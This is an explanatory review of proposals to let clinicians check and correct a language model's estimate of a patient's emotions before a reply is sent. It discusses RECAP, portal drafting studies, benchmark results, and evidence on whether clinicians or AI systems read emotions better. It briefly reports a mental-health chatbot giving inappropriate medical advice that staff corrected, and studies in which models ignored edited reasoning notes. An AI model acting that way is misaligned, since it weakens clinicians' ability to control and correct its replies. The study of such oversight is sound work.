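# Clinician review of an AI system's reading of a patient's emotions before it replies

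## What would the clinician review, and when?

Some medical chatbots and messaging tools estimate what a patient is feeling and adjust their reply to fit. Researchers have proposed that a clinician check that estimate, and correct it where it looks wrong, before letting a reply go out. The tools run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write new text. Hospitals already use such models to draft answers to patients' messages, and clinicians review those drafts. Reviewing the model's estimate of the patient's emotions would be a further step. Nobody seems to have tested it, so most of the evidence about how it might go comes indirectly from clinicians reviewing other AI output, mainly drafts.

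### One message from arrival to reply

*RECAP* (Srinivasan, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for making a language model work through a patient's likely emotions in explicit steps before it answers. Its running example is an invented message from a patient who learned of a cancer diagnosis last month. The patient writes that "the chemo is making me so sick", is scared that this will not get any better, and does not know what to say to sons who keep asking if everything is okay.

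Suppose the message comes in through a patient portal, the secure website or app where patients and their care team exchange messages. Nearly 90% of health systems in the United States have one, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, and patients use them to ask questions, request refills and follow up on test results. When the message reaches the clinician's inbox, the clinician could read it, see the words "chemo" and "so sick", and call the patient without any AI involved.

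In many hospitals, though, software processes a patient's message before a clinician sees it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes this process at a large Dutch academic hospital in the spring of 2024. One language model sorted each incoming message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. The software then combined the instructions for that category with the message and selected facts from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies, medication list and coming appointments. A second model, GPT-4, used this material to write a draft reply. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and chose whether to start from the draft or from a blank page. The software did not let anyone send a draft unreviewed.

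Nothing in that route shows the clinician what the model made of the patient's feelings. A system built like RECAP would add a step before the drafting. For the chemotherapy message it rates anxiety, fear and overwhelm as very likely, guilt and helplessness as likely, sadness as neutral and hope as unlikely, and the model then writes its reply with those ratings in front of it. This is an emotional reading: an AI system's estimate of what a patient is feeling and how strongly, kept separate from the reply based on it. (RECAP's ratings strictly concern how likely each emotion is, which is not quite the same as how strong it is.)

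The clinician can correct the reading as well as the draft. An oncology nurse who has met the family might think the line about the sons matters most in the message, and move guilt to the top of the list. If the system then rewrites the reply from the corrected list, the nurse has made an override. Unlike an ordinary edit, which changes the wording of one draft, an override changes the reading that the system bases the draft on.

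The clinician can next review the draft reply, as in the Dutch hospital. After the reply is sent, the clinician or a colleague can read the whole exchange and follow up on anything that went wrong. This later check may be useful, but the patient will already have read the reply. "Review before contact" therefore means checking the AI system's reading of the patient's emotions, the draft, or both before the patient receives anything.

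### What each approval covers

The clinician would check the AI system's reading of the patient's emotions, its draft reply, and the conversation once it has taken place. Approval of one does not carry over to the others.

Suppose the nurse reviews the ratings for the chemotherapy message and agrees with all of them. The patient is frightened and overwhelmed. The draft acknowledges this kindly and well, then advises that vomiting is normal during treatment and can wait until the next infusion. If the patient cannot keep fluids down, that advice is dangerous, and the nurse could not have caught it by checking the list of emotions, however carefully. There is some evidence for this worry. When Srinivasan and colleagues ran their method on a benchmark of health conversations, accuracy scores fell somewhat while communication scores rose, although the underlying models were the same.

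Clinicians who rate AI drafts also treat tone and medical content as different matters. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians score AI drafts for 51 patient messages, with separate marks for correctness and empathy. The clinicians agreed with one another fairly well about empathy (a weighted kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and rather poorly about correctness (0.25). Kappa can be low simply because most scores are close together, so the 0.25 may overstate how much they disagreed. The evidence is also indirect, since none of the six saw an AI's reading of a patient's emotions. Still, it gives no reason to assume that a draft's medical content is correct because a reviewer is satisfied with its tone.

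A reply's emotional tone and its medical content overlap. To a patient who is scared that this won't get any better, "It will get better" is both a comfort and a prognosis. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) addresses this problem in a related task, where a language model rewrites a physician's reply to make it warmer. The model's instructions forbid new medical facts, new advice, false reassurance and alarming language. These rules are probably needed because asking for more warmth can change the medical content. In review before contact, an override produces a new draft, so any approval of the old draft lapses and the clinician has to read the medical content again.

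*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* proposes reversing the order, so that the clinician writes the answer and the AI system only refines its tone, as an "empathic enhancer". The advantage is that a clinician has vouched for the medical content before the AI system adjusts the tone. Somebody would still need to compare the warmer version with the original.

Approving a draft reply does not mean approving the system's reading of the patient's emotions. A clinician can turn a poor draft into an excellent reply and still leave the mistaken ratings in the system. This hardly matters for a single message, but it would matter if the system carried its ratings forward, and Srinivasan and colleagues suggest extending RECAP to follow a patient's emotions over several turns. A patient whom the system wrongly rated as hopeful in March could then get a breezy reply in April.

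A clinician who reads the conversation afterwards can see the patient's answer, which wasn't available to either earlier check. If the patient writes back that the fear is manageable and the sons are the problem, that is better evidence about the system's reading of the patient's emotions than any clinician's guess. The answer comes too late to change the first reply, but it may help with the second.

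### Written messages and live chat

People often describe all of these arrangements as having a "human in the loop". The phrase means that a person takes part in an automated process when they can still change its result, but it doesn't specify when that is. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues use it for the compulsory check of a draft before sending. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, use it for clinicians or trained staff who review conversations for harmful output and signs of distress. A hospital could truthfully claim a human in the loop under either meaning, but only the first guarantees that a clinician sees the reply before the patient does.

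Portal messages suit that kind of check because patients don't expect an answer within seconds. This also leaves time for RECAP's steps, which need several calls to the language model. Srinivasan and colleagues consider these calls acceptable for written consultations but a possible obstacle in real time.

But waiting can harm patients, and they already face delays. In *Where is this coming from?* (2026), a study of how people look for information around pregnancy and birth, one portal user described a false sense of accessibility: "We feel like we can send a message 24/7." In this user's experience, no answer came. Clinicians in the same study reported that too little time is set aside for messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 366 studies and found similar complaints about delayed responses, as well as patients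 who were unsure what counts as a non-urgent message. If a second check keeps messages in the queue longer, a patient who is vomiting may have to wait behind a dozen refill requests.

Some sorting by urgency would have to come first. Srinivasan and colleagues rule out RECAP for triage, emergent symptoms and risk of self-harm, because attention to feelings can dilute urgency. RECAP may therefore not be suitable for their own chemotherapy example, at least until somebody has asked the patient how severe the symptoms described as "so sick" are.

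Live chat is different because every turn would have to pause for the reviewer. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, participants sent an average of 260 messages each to Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, and spent a little over six hours with it in four weeks, or roughly one message every minute and a half. Clinicians in the Dutch portal study took about two and a half minutes per reply. At that pace, approving every turn would add nearly eleven hours of waiting to six hours of conversation. Chat turns are shorter than portal replies and a practised reviewer would probably be quicker, but even a fraction of that delay would make the conversation awkward.

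Staff overseeing the Therabot trial intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot, such as medical advice. Olisaeloka and colleagues judge that manual review of every interaction is unlikely to scale outside a study. They suggest using software to flag risky conversations for a person to review.

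Another option is to let the conversation run while a clinician watches. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, did this with AMIE, a Google system that took the medical histories of 100 patients by text chat before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician followed each chat by screen-sharing and had instructions to interrupt on any of four grounds:

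- immediate concern about harm to the patient or others
- significant emotional distress related to the AI interaction
- potential clinical harm
- the patient's own request to stop

No chat had to be stopped. Right after each chat, the physician went over the conversation with the patient and corrected any errors. The clinician at the appointment received the transcript and a summary.

The physicians supervised carefully, but AMIE's replies reached the patient without anyone's prior approval. The physicians also judged distress themselves, with no AI estimate to accept or correct. The researchers excluded patients whose main complaint concerned mental health, so we can learn little from the absence of interruptions about the conversations where an emotional misreading would be most likely to do damage.

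### Where the proposal comes from

Little has been written about correcting the reading itself. The RECAP paper mentions it in its conclusion, where Srinivasan and colleagues imagine future work connecting the emotional ratings to clinical decision-support software, "allowing physicians to review and adjust the AI's emotional assessment before patient interaction". They do not say what the physician's screen would look like, who would do the checking or whether it would happen for every message. Their discussion of related work adds only that visible ratings would let healthcare providers understand the system's decisions and override them where necessary. In the team's own evaluations, oncology research fellows judged finished replies to invented patients, and no clinician changed a reading.

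No published study appears to have had clinicians adjust an AI system's reading of a patient's emotions before the patient received the reply, though there is related work. A small number of the 21 mental-health chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed let users, rather than clinicians, confirm or correct the system's label for their emotional state. *Optimizing large language models for detecting symptoms of depression/anxiety* tested models on secure messages from patients with diabetes, but its aim was screening and referral, so the models' output flagged possible symptoms and was not used to shape a reply.

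One reason for such a step is that clinicians miss emotional cues in writing. *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* found that clinicians left patients' emotional cues unanswered more often than earlier studies of face-to-face visits would suggest. The paper reports little sign of deliberate neglect and describes the volume of messages as a likely influence. The label "guilt: likely" on the screen might draw a tired clinician's eye to the sentence about the sons, but it might also become another prompt that clinicians click past.

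Clinician review could have three benefits, but each still needs to be tested. The first is safety. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that patients often play down their distress, and that RECAP may then underestimate the risk and respond too gently. A clinician who knows the patient could catch this. But clinicians can also misjudge a patient's feelings, so a fair test would have to count the errors reviewers introduce as well as those they correct.

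Changing one rating of the patient's emotions may be quicker than rewriting three paragraphs, but the clinician must still check the medical content of whatever the system writes next. Reviewing the rating therefore adds to the workload unless it saves more effort in editing than it takes. Cao and colleagues similarly point out that, with ordinary drafts, less perceived editing does not necessarily mean less work, because somebody may still have to verify the patient's details and the recommendations.

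The case for trust depends on openness. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that in healthcare, knowing why a system gave an answer may matter as much as getting a good one. That seems reasonable for the clinician, who sees the ratings. The patient may never see them, and might or might not like to learn that a program had scored their fear and a nurse had changed the score. Any test would need to ask both the clinician and the patient.

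*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* calls for randomised trials of its own arrangement, in which the AI system only adjusts the tone, to measure patient satisfaction and clinician workload. No such trial has tested overrides, in which a clinician corrects the system's reading of the patient's emotions. The nearest large body of evidence is the 35 studies of AI-drafted portal replies that Guo and colleagues counted. It is indirect because it concerns the text of the replies, not such corrections.

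## How can an AI system show its emotional reading and let a clinician change it?

A clinician can correct an AI system's emotional reading only if the reading appears on the screen in a form they can edit. Ordinarily, a language model writes a sympathetic reply in one step, so the clinician can correct only the wording. RECAP (Reflect, Extract, Calibrate, Align and Produce) makes the model write out its view of the patient first. It uses only prompts, and software builds each later prompt from the model's answer to the previous one, so nobody has to retrain the model.

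### From a patient's message to a list of ratings

RECAP's stages draw on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how a person evaluates an event. People judge whether the event matters to their goals, who can act on it, and whether they can cope. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, losing control over one's health might bring fear and helplessness, while support from loved ones might bring gratitude and hope. Two patients with the same diagnosis can therefore feel different emotions and need different replies.

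The theory is useful to a designer because it adds a step between the message and the emotion. A program that goes straight from "chemo" to "afraid" gives the clinician only a label to accept or reject. If it also records that the patient seems to have little control over the treatment, the clinician can see the reason for the label and may know that the reason is wrong.

In the first stage, the model summarises the message in a few neutral sentences. For the chemotherapy message, the summary describes someone who is seriously ill, is having a hard time with the treatment, and feels "overwhelmed and anxious about the future". This is fair, but it leaves out the sons. The summary also uses two emotion words that the patient didn't (the patient wrote "scared"), although the stages for naming emotions come later.

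Next, the model picks three psychological factors that could shape the patient's feelings, without a fixed list to choose from, and rates each one. Here it rates control as low, uncertainty about the outcome as high, and support as moderate because the family is present but the patient seems somewhat isolated.

The third stage typically produces five to seven candidate emotions. The chemotherapy example has seven: anxiety, fear, overwhelm, sadness, hope, guilt and helplessness. But the prompt in the paper's appendix specifies only three to five, so a hospital that copied it would get a shorter list, which might not include guilt.

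The model then rates how likely each emotion is, using one of five phrases, and a fixed table turns the phrase into a number:

| Rating | Number | Examples from the chemotherapy message |
|---|---|---|
| very likely | 0.95 | anxiety, fear, overwhelm |
| likely | 0.75 | guilt |
| neutral | 0.50 | sadness |
| unlikely | 0.25 | hope |
| very unlikely | 0.05 | – |

Finally, the model writes the reply from a prompt that again contains the patient's original message, now with the emotional ratings and an instruction to write like a trusted friend or counsellor. The reply should first name the highest-rated feelings and tell the patient that they are understandable before offering guidance. The paper's example begins "I'm really sorry you're feeling so overwhelmed and anxious about your diagnosis".

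A clinician could step in after any of the first four stages. Putting the sons back into the summary might help more than changing a rating, because the model chooses its psychological factors from the summary and those factors affect the ratings. But the clinician would have to read more. Srinivasan and colleagues present the ratings as the part for clinicians to review, which seems sensible, since a busy nurse can take in seven words and seven numbers at a glance.

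### An override worked through

Suppose the oncology nurse knows from clinic visits that the patient is coping reasonably well with the treatment and worries mainly about their sons. The nurse could override the AI's reading by raising guilt from 0.75 to 0.95 and lowering anxiety from 0.95 to 0.50, then ask for a new draft.

The opening of the reply should change first, to start with the sons' question and how hard it is to answer, perhaps with "It must be hard when your sons ask if you're okay and you don't know what to tell them." The guidance should also shift from general comfort about treatment to ways of talking with the sons. For instance, the patient could tell them that some days are bad and that the care team is helping, or bring them to an appointment.

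The medical content should stay the same when the nurse overrides the emotional reading. Both drafts need to ask how severe the sickness is and whether the patient can keep fluids down. If the second draft drops either question, the override has changed more than the nurse asked for.

Even in this simple case, the ratings are an awkward way to express what the nurse means. Fear and overwhelm are still at 0.95, so guilt is now tied with them and the reply may well open with fear. To put the sons first, the nurse would have to lower the fear rating as well, although the patient said outright that they were scared.

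Lowering anxiety to 0.50 isn't quite right either, because it literally means that the patient is as likely to be anxious as not. The nurse thinks that the patient is anxious, but that the anxiety matters less today than the sons do. RECAP's scale covers how likely an emotion is, but not how much the reply should dwell on it.

The rating also leaves out what the guilt is about. A patient might feel guilty about worrying the children, missing work or putting off a check-up, and all three would look the same on the screen. In this example the model can probably connect the guilt to the sons, because the message mentions them. If the nurse had heard about them only in the clinic, the nurse could not let the model know about them by changing the numbers. A typed note ("main worry is what to tell the sons") would help more than any rating, and it could go in the context slot that RECAP's reply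 prompt already has.

A new draft that does exactly what the nurse asked also carries some risk. The patient never used the word "guilt", and a reply that opens with "You must feel so guilty" could hurt a patient who hadn't felt guilty until then. The nurse would therefore need to check the draft's tone as well as its medical content.

### Do the ratings drive the reply?

All of this assumes that the model uses the ratings when it writes, which it may not. The reply prompt also contains the patient's message, so the model can infer the patient's emotions from that and write its reply regardless of the ratings. Srinivasan and colleagues don't report testing whether changing the ratings changes the reply.

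Indirect evidence from other tasks suggests that edits of this kind often fail. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write intermediate notes before reaching a decision. In one task, the model marked a chemistry answer by filling in a true-or-false rubric and then gave a total score. The researchers edited the notes and asked for the decision again. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule connects the notes to the decision, so every edit had exactly one right result.

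The models' decisions often matched their own notes before the edit but not after it. On three of the four tasks, requiring consistency after the edit as well as before lowered the share of consistent cases by about 18 to 23 percentage points on average. Llama-3.1-8B, also the smallest model in the RECAP experiments, gave a fact-checking verdict that agreed with its own checklist in 51% of cases before the edit, and in 26% both before and after.

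Two of the findings are particularly discouraging for overrides. Edits that corrected a mistake in the notes changed the decision less reliably than edits that introduced one, and an override is meant to be a correction. The models also tended to ignore the notes when they could work out the answer from the original material. On a task that involved predicting a short program's output, a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 66% to 24%, apparently because it could read the program and skip the edited notes. In RECAP, the model could similarly rely on the patient's message and ignore the clinician's override.

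Firmer instructions to obey the notes helped only a little and sometimes made things worse, but moving the last step from the model to a separate tool that applied the rule exactly nearly closed the gap. RECAP can't simply adopt this solution, since no fixed rule turns "guilt: 0.95" into a kind paragraph, though software could at least check that the draft mentions the emotion the clinician put first. The tool's success also suggests that the models often failed because the rule was hard for them to apply. Writing a sentence about guilt involves no such calculation, so RECAP may follow edits better than these results imply.

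Even if a clinician's override changes the reply, it may change it too little. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write at requested levels of pleasantness and energy, each on a scale from −1 to +1. They kept the prompts fixed, varied the requested level, and used a separate program to measure the emotional tone of the output. The slope of measured tone against requested tone is 1 if the tone moves exactly as far as the request, and 0 if the tone doesn't change with the request.

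The slope was 0.26 for pleasantness and 0.13 for energy. When Kim and Khalid asked for the most pleasant tone possible, the output reached only about 0.19. The correlation between requested and measured pleasantness was 0.94, so anyone who checked only whether the tone moved in the right direction would have thought the control worked. Training with more extreme examples raised the slope for pleasantness to 0.40 but did little for energy. This evidence is indirect too, because it concerns the tone the model expresses and not its reading of a patient. Still, a nurse who moves guilt up by one step could easily get back a draft that has barely changed.

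The same method would work for testing RECAP. Researchers could take the chemotherapy message, keep every other rating constant, and generate perhaps twenty replies at each of the five guilt values. Readers who didn't know the settings would then score how fully each reply addresses the patient's guilt, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). If the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.48 as the guilt rating went from 0.05 to 0.95, the slope would be 0.18 divided by 0.90, or 0.2, and clinicians would have good reason to think the rating gives them only weak control over the replies.

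The test needs many replies at each setting because RECAP's wording varies from run to run even when its inputs stay the same. A nurse who overrides a rating and sees a different draft may credit the override for a change that would have happened anyway. Researchers should generate some new drafts from unchanged ratings as a comparison and check whether the medical advice shifts along with the tone. A stricter test would use the ratings from a different patient's message. If readers liked those replies just as much, the ratings would be adding little to the replies.

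People would probably have to do the scoring. Srinivasan and colleagues had five language models score replies that clinicians had also rated. The models' scores for how well a reply recognised the patient's emotions correlated with the clinicians' scores at only 0.27 to 0.44.

### Do the ratings deserve to be called probabilities?

Srinivasan and colleagues call the numbers probabilities. To be useful as probabilities, they would have to be calibrated, meaning that patients feel about three-quarters of the emotions the system rates at 0.75. But in RECAP, the model only outputs the word "likely", and the table always converts it to 0.75, whether patients feel those emotions half of the time or nearly always.

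Nobody has compared RECAP's numbers with what patients report feeling. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that stating uncertainty as a probability reduces overconfidence and could let a system hold back when it is unsure. But a system can hold back at the right moments only if its numbers reliably reflect how often it is wrong.

A proper check would require asking people what they felt. Kearns (2023), in *Enhancing Empathy in Text-Based Teletherapy with Emotional State Inference*, did this through a text-message journaling exercise in which an automated system asked people about an event from that day and then how it had made them feel. This produced 3,465 pairs of events and emotions, with 217 different descriptions of emotional states. Kearns asked people directly because outside observers tend to supply the emotion they would expect. For example, an observer might assume that someone who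 has just accomplished something feels pride, when the person may feel guilt. A similar exercise with patients could show how often a reading labelled "likely" is correct.

Even a well-calibrated likelihood wouldn't show how strong an emotion is. A patient who is certainly a little worried and a patient who is certainly in a panic should both get 0.95 for anxiety, but they need very different replies. The RECAP paper sometimes calls the ratings likelihoods and sometimes intensities, though its prompt tells the model to rate only likelihood. Until somebody has tested the numbers, it would be better to show clinicians the verbal ratings, such as "likely", because a number such as 0.75 looks like a measurement rather than a judgement.

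### How RECAP performed

The published tests of RECAP measured how well models handled emotional questions and how much clinicians liked the replies, but no clinician used the override in any of the tests.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran RECAP on three models with freely downloadable weights: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. The number before "B" is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. They compared RECAP with three simpler prompts. One gave only the task, one added an instruction to analyse the emotions closely, and one told the model to be an empathetic, supportive clinician.

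RECAP was tested on four benchmarks. EmoBench has multiple-choice questions about social situations, such as what a woman should do when her bullied younger brother begs her not to tell their parents. In SECEU, the model divides ten points among four emotions that a character in a story might feel, and scores better the closer it comes to the human consensus. EQ-Bench3 rates models on role-played conversations, using a relative scale like the one for chess players. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The table gives the score with the plain prompt first, then with RECAP.

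| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBench, share correct | 0.351 → 0.450 | 0.613 → 0.648 | 0.783 → 0.825 |
| SECEU, emotional quotient | 58.3 → 71.3 | 96.4 → 109.2 | 110.5 → 115.2 |
| EQ-Bench3, relative rating | 1032 → 1101 | 1281 → 1308 | 1474 → 1484 |
| HealthBench, overall | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.37 → 0.41 | 0.46 → 0.54 |
| HealthBench, communication | 0.21 → 0.22 | 0.42 → 0.53 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
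| HealthBench, accuracy | 0.09 → 0.07 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.17 → 0.14 |

RECAP beat the plain prompt on all three emotional tests with all three models, but some of these results are uncertain. Each score is an average of three runs, and on EmoBench the runs varied so much that the standard errors for the smallest model (0.13 and 0.20) are larger than its gain of 0.10. That model's gains on SECEU and EQ-Bench3 are much clearer.

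RECAP's benefit on the emotional tests shrinks as the models get larger, falling from 69 points to 10 on EQ-Bench3. On EmoBench, the simple instruction to analyse emotions matched RECAP with the largest model and did slightly better with the middle one. The best models now available are well ahead of all three tested and may need little such help. In that case, a hospital might keep RECAP's stages mainly to give clinicians something to inspect.

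The trend is the opposite on HealthBench, where the largest model gained the most overall. But most of that gain doesn't seem to depend on the ratings. Telling gpt-oss-120B to act as a supportive clinician, with no list of emotions, raised its overall score from 0.46 to 0.52, compared with 0.54 using RECAP.

Accuracy scores fell slightly with every model. The two simpler empathetic prompts generally lowered them too, so the problem may be prompting for empathy in general. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that replies can lose accuracy by leaving out key information, and they treat the trade-off as a choice for whoever deploys the system. A hospital that wants precision can use a plain prompt, and one that wants supportive messages can use RECAP. But many patients, including the one in the chemotherapy example, need both precision and support in the same message.

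For the human evaluation, two oncology research fellows rated replies to invented patients. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios from material such as anonymised charts and patients' questions about chemotherapy, and clinicians approved each one. In one, a 60-year-old grandmother with metastatic breast cancer wanted to know how to be honest about palliative treatment without her family thinking she was giving up.

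The fellows first rated 100 single replies, four for each of 25 scenarios, without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, RECAP averaged 3.41 and the three simpler prompts averaged between 2.93 and 2.95. RECAP's lead was largest for supportiveness (0.67 points) and recognition of the patient's emotions (0.59), and smaller for completeness (0.29). It averaged higher than the plain prompt in 19 of the 25 scenarios and higher than the supportive-clinician prompt in 22. But every method, including RECAP, was weakest at recognising emotions.

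They then rated 20 conversations of three turns each, with GPT-5 playing the patient. RECAP's lead almost disappeared, with a score of 3.77 against 3.71 for the plain prompt. RECAP won five of the ten scenarios, lost four and tied one. Srinivasan and colleagues link this to RECAP treating each turn separately and keeping no record of how the patient's feelings have developed. A longer conversation also gives an ordinary model more context.

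Only two oncologists did the rating, so it is hard to know whether other oncologists, let alone patients, would also prefer RECAP's single replies.

Specialists may also differ about what a patient is feeling, in which case two of them could override the same reading in different directions.

### Where RECAP is likely to fail

Some of RECAP's weaknesses come from working in stages. If the model misunderstands the situation in its summary, the mistake can carry through the factors into the ratings and produce what Srinivasan and colleagues describe as a confident but distorted profile. The clinician would see "very likely" beside the wrong emotion, with no sign that the error began three steps earlier. Displaying the summary next to the ratings would help, but it would give the clinician more to read.

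The stages also cost money. RECAP uses roughly three to five times as many tokens as a single prompt, and providers usually charge for tokens, which are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An override would add to the cost because the system would have to write the reply again, but it wouldn't have to repeat the earlier stages if the clinician changed only the ratings.

RECAP also works best when patients state their feelings openly. A clinician couldn't tell from the screen whether a patient is calm or playing down their distress. RECAP uses only text, so it misses the pauses and tone of voice that might reveal that distress in person.

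The listed emotions may also not fit a patient's culture. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that control, agency and uncertainty reflect Western clinical norms, and that some patients may think more in terms of duty, stigma or obligations to family. In the chemotherapy example, the parent could easily feel that they are failing in a duty to their sons, which isn't quite guilt and might never appear among the candidates. A clinician should therefore be able to add an emotion in their own words as well as move the ones already listed.

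An override is not enough in an emergency or when there is a risk of self-harm. Srinivasan and colleagues rule out using RECAP in these situations. If the nurse sees that a patient may be in danger, the nurse should stop the draft and contact the patient.

### Other ways to represent an emotion

A system can show much less than RECAP does. *EmoMed* (Nasonov, Glazkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical question-answering system that reduces the user's feelings to one word, such as "anxious" or "hopeful". GPT-4o picks the word from the user's text and any image, and the system adjusts the tone and structure of its reply to match. If GPT-4o's answer isn't a recognisable emotion, the system defaults to "neutral".

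EmoMed doesn't show the word to a clinician, but that step would be simple to add, and a clinician could override the word very quickly by swapping it for another. However, a single word would lose most of the chemotherapy message. The system might choose "overwhelmed", and a nurse who changed that to "guilty" would leave out the patient's fear. Nasonov and colleagues themselves list the single label as a limitation.

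In a blinded comparison, 34 of 44 participants preferred the version that took account of emotion, though the paper's methods section gives the number of participants as 48. They were aged 19 to 37, and the paper doesn't describe them as patients. The comparison version lacked both the detected word and the instructions to respond to emotion, so the preference could have come from the instructions alone. As with RECAP, nobody tested the effect of changing the detected word.

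*Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support* describes the Empathic-CDSS, which Zhang, Bae and colleagues built to explain predictions about when someone is intoxicated from cannabis. The system reads the emotions of the person using the software, who would normally be a clinician, rather than the patient's. It analyses the user's face through a webcam and the text they type, and it places emotions on two scales, pleasantness and arousal (how energetic a person is). It gives a stressed or uncertain user a more supportive, step-by-step explanation and a calm user a shorter summary.

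Zhang and colleagues' system lets the user inspect the reasons for its predictions, in charts and plain language, and summarizes the emotions it has detected. The paper describes no way to correct the emotional reading. That is a pity, because the user is the best judge of whether a reading of their own feelings is right, while a clinician who overrides RECAP is still guessing at a patient's.

Only four of the 33 people who tried the system were clinicians or other medical experts. Several users reported that the adjustments sometimes changed the focus of the explanations, and some responses became so supportive that they no longer directly addressed the clinical question. One user said the detected sentiment seemed to affect the output "by a large margin", which is the opposite of the problem Kim and Khalid found. Zhang and colleagues suggest adjustable levels of empathy as future work.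 This would change how strongly the system reacts to an emotion, but it would not correct a misread emotion.

Two scales would also work poorly for the nurse's override. Anxiety and guilt are both unpleasant, so replacing one with the other might barely change the patient's position on them, even though the reply should change substantially.

An early prototype that Kearns built for text-based therapy seems to be the closest anyone has come to a working override. In place of patients, hired actors played parents and other family members caring for children with asthma, and an operator answered them. To write an empathetic response, the operator chose a sentence template with a gap for an emotion, filled the gap with a word the AI system had predicted, such as "stressed", or typed a different one, and then adjusted the wording to fit. The chosen word goes straight into the sentence, so there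 is no doubt about whether the reply will reflect the edit, but the template makes the reply formulaic.

When care providers tried the prototype, Kearns used an eye tracker to see where they looked. They looked mostly at the latest message, the box where they typed, and the simple empathetic responses nearby. They spent little time labelling emotions. Kearns hid the emotional information in the next version, and a later study with 20 providers tested suggested replies but not the editing of emotions.

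This doesn't prove that clinicians would ignore RECAP's ratings. The prototype's screen was crowded, and the providers felt pressed to answer quickly because the actors thought they were talking to a machine. A clinician answering portal messages between appointments would have more time for each reply, but might not be much more patient. Pandemic safety rules ended the eye tracking before Kearns could repeat it with a simpler layout.

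## Who reads patients' emotions more accurately, the AI or the clinician?

A clinician's override improves on the AI's emotional reading only if the clinician tends to be right when the two disagree. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, by having clinicians and an AI system read the same messages and then asking the patients who was right. Researchers have instead tested clinicians and AI systems separately, using very different ways of deciding the right answer.

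### Who decides what a patient feels?

To check the rating "guilt: likely" for the chemotherapy patient, a researcher could ask the patient, take a majority vote among outsiders who have read the message, or use expert judgment or a theory to determine what someone in that position would normally feel. The patient might report feeling mostly tired, while the outsiders vote for fear and the theory predicts helplessness.

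Language models do very well on emotional intelligence tests whose answers come from experts or a theory. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for the people who took the tests in the original validation studies. Alfonso is fictional, so nobody can check the answer against his own account. The scores suggest that models can identify what people usually feel in a given situation, and a clinician's correction matters most when a patient feels something else.

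Scores are much lower when the correct answer comes from the person who had the feeling. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users in the United States upload 729 of their own posts and mark which of 27 emotions, or "neutral", each one expressed. Strangers and five language models then labelled the same posts. On average across the emotions, the models' majority vote identified 50% of the writers' own labels. Strangers of the same age group, gender and race identified 29%, and strangers who differed on at least two of those traits identified 24%. However, the models were no more precise than the strangers, and fewer than 40% of the labels chosen by either group matched the writer's.

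The models read emotions more accurately than the strangers did, but neither did well. Some authors had labeled their posts "neutral" despite plainly emotional wording, which no outsider could have guessed.

Speech shows a similar gap. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models on recordings of people who spoke for about two minutes and then rated how pleasant and how energetic they felt. The models had learned mostly from strangers' ratings of other speakers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, they agreed with the speakers at about 0.3 for pleasantness and close to 0 for energy. One model matched outside observers' ratings of energy at 0.48 but the speakers' own at only 0.03, so a company could truthfully advertise 0.48 to a hospital for a system that barely matches how energetic patients say they feel.

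In the same experiments, agreement on pleasantness rose to 0.8 for gpt-oss-20B, one of the models in the RECAP tests, when the speaker was talking about something of great personal importance. That model also decided which recordings counted as important, so the test needs repeating with independent judges. Still, few subjects are more personal than one's own cancer, so patients' messages about it may be easier to read than most.

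Expertise doesn't necessarily make an outsider's judgment agree better with the person's own. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), people who had sought support rated how understood, accepted and cared for they felt. Crowdworkers' ratings of the same conversations agreed with theirs only modestly (median weighted kappa 0.33), and trained experts' agreed even less (0.11). This evidence is indirect because people rated how supported they felt, not which emotions they had. The support seekers also gave mostly high scores, which may explain some of the gap.

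### How well do clinicians recognise distress?

Studies have compared oncologists' judgement with patients' own answers for decades, and the oncologists have done poorly. The largest, *Psychiatric morbidity and its recognition by doctors in patients with cancer* (Fallowfield, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2001), followed 143 doctors and 2,297 patients in British cancer clinics. Each patient filled in a 12-question screening form for psychological problems before the consultation. After the consultation, the doctor, who hadn't seen the form, rated the patient's distress.

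| Patient's questionnaire | Doctor saw distress | Doctor saw none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable psychological problem | 242 | 595 | 837 |
| No probable problem | 222 | 1,238 | 1,460 |

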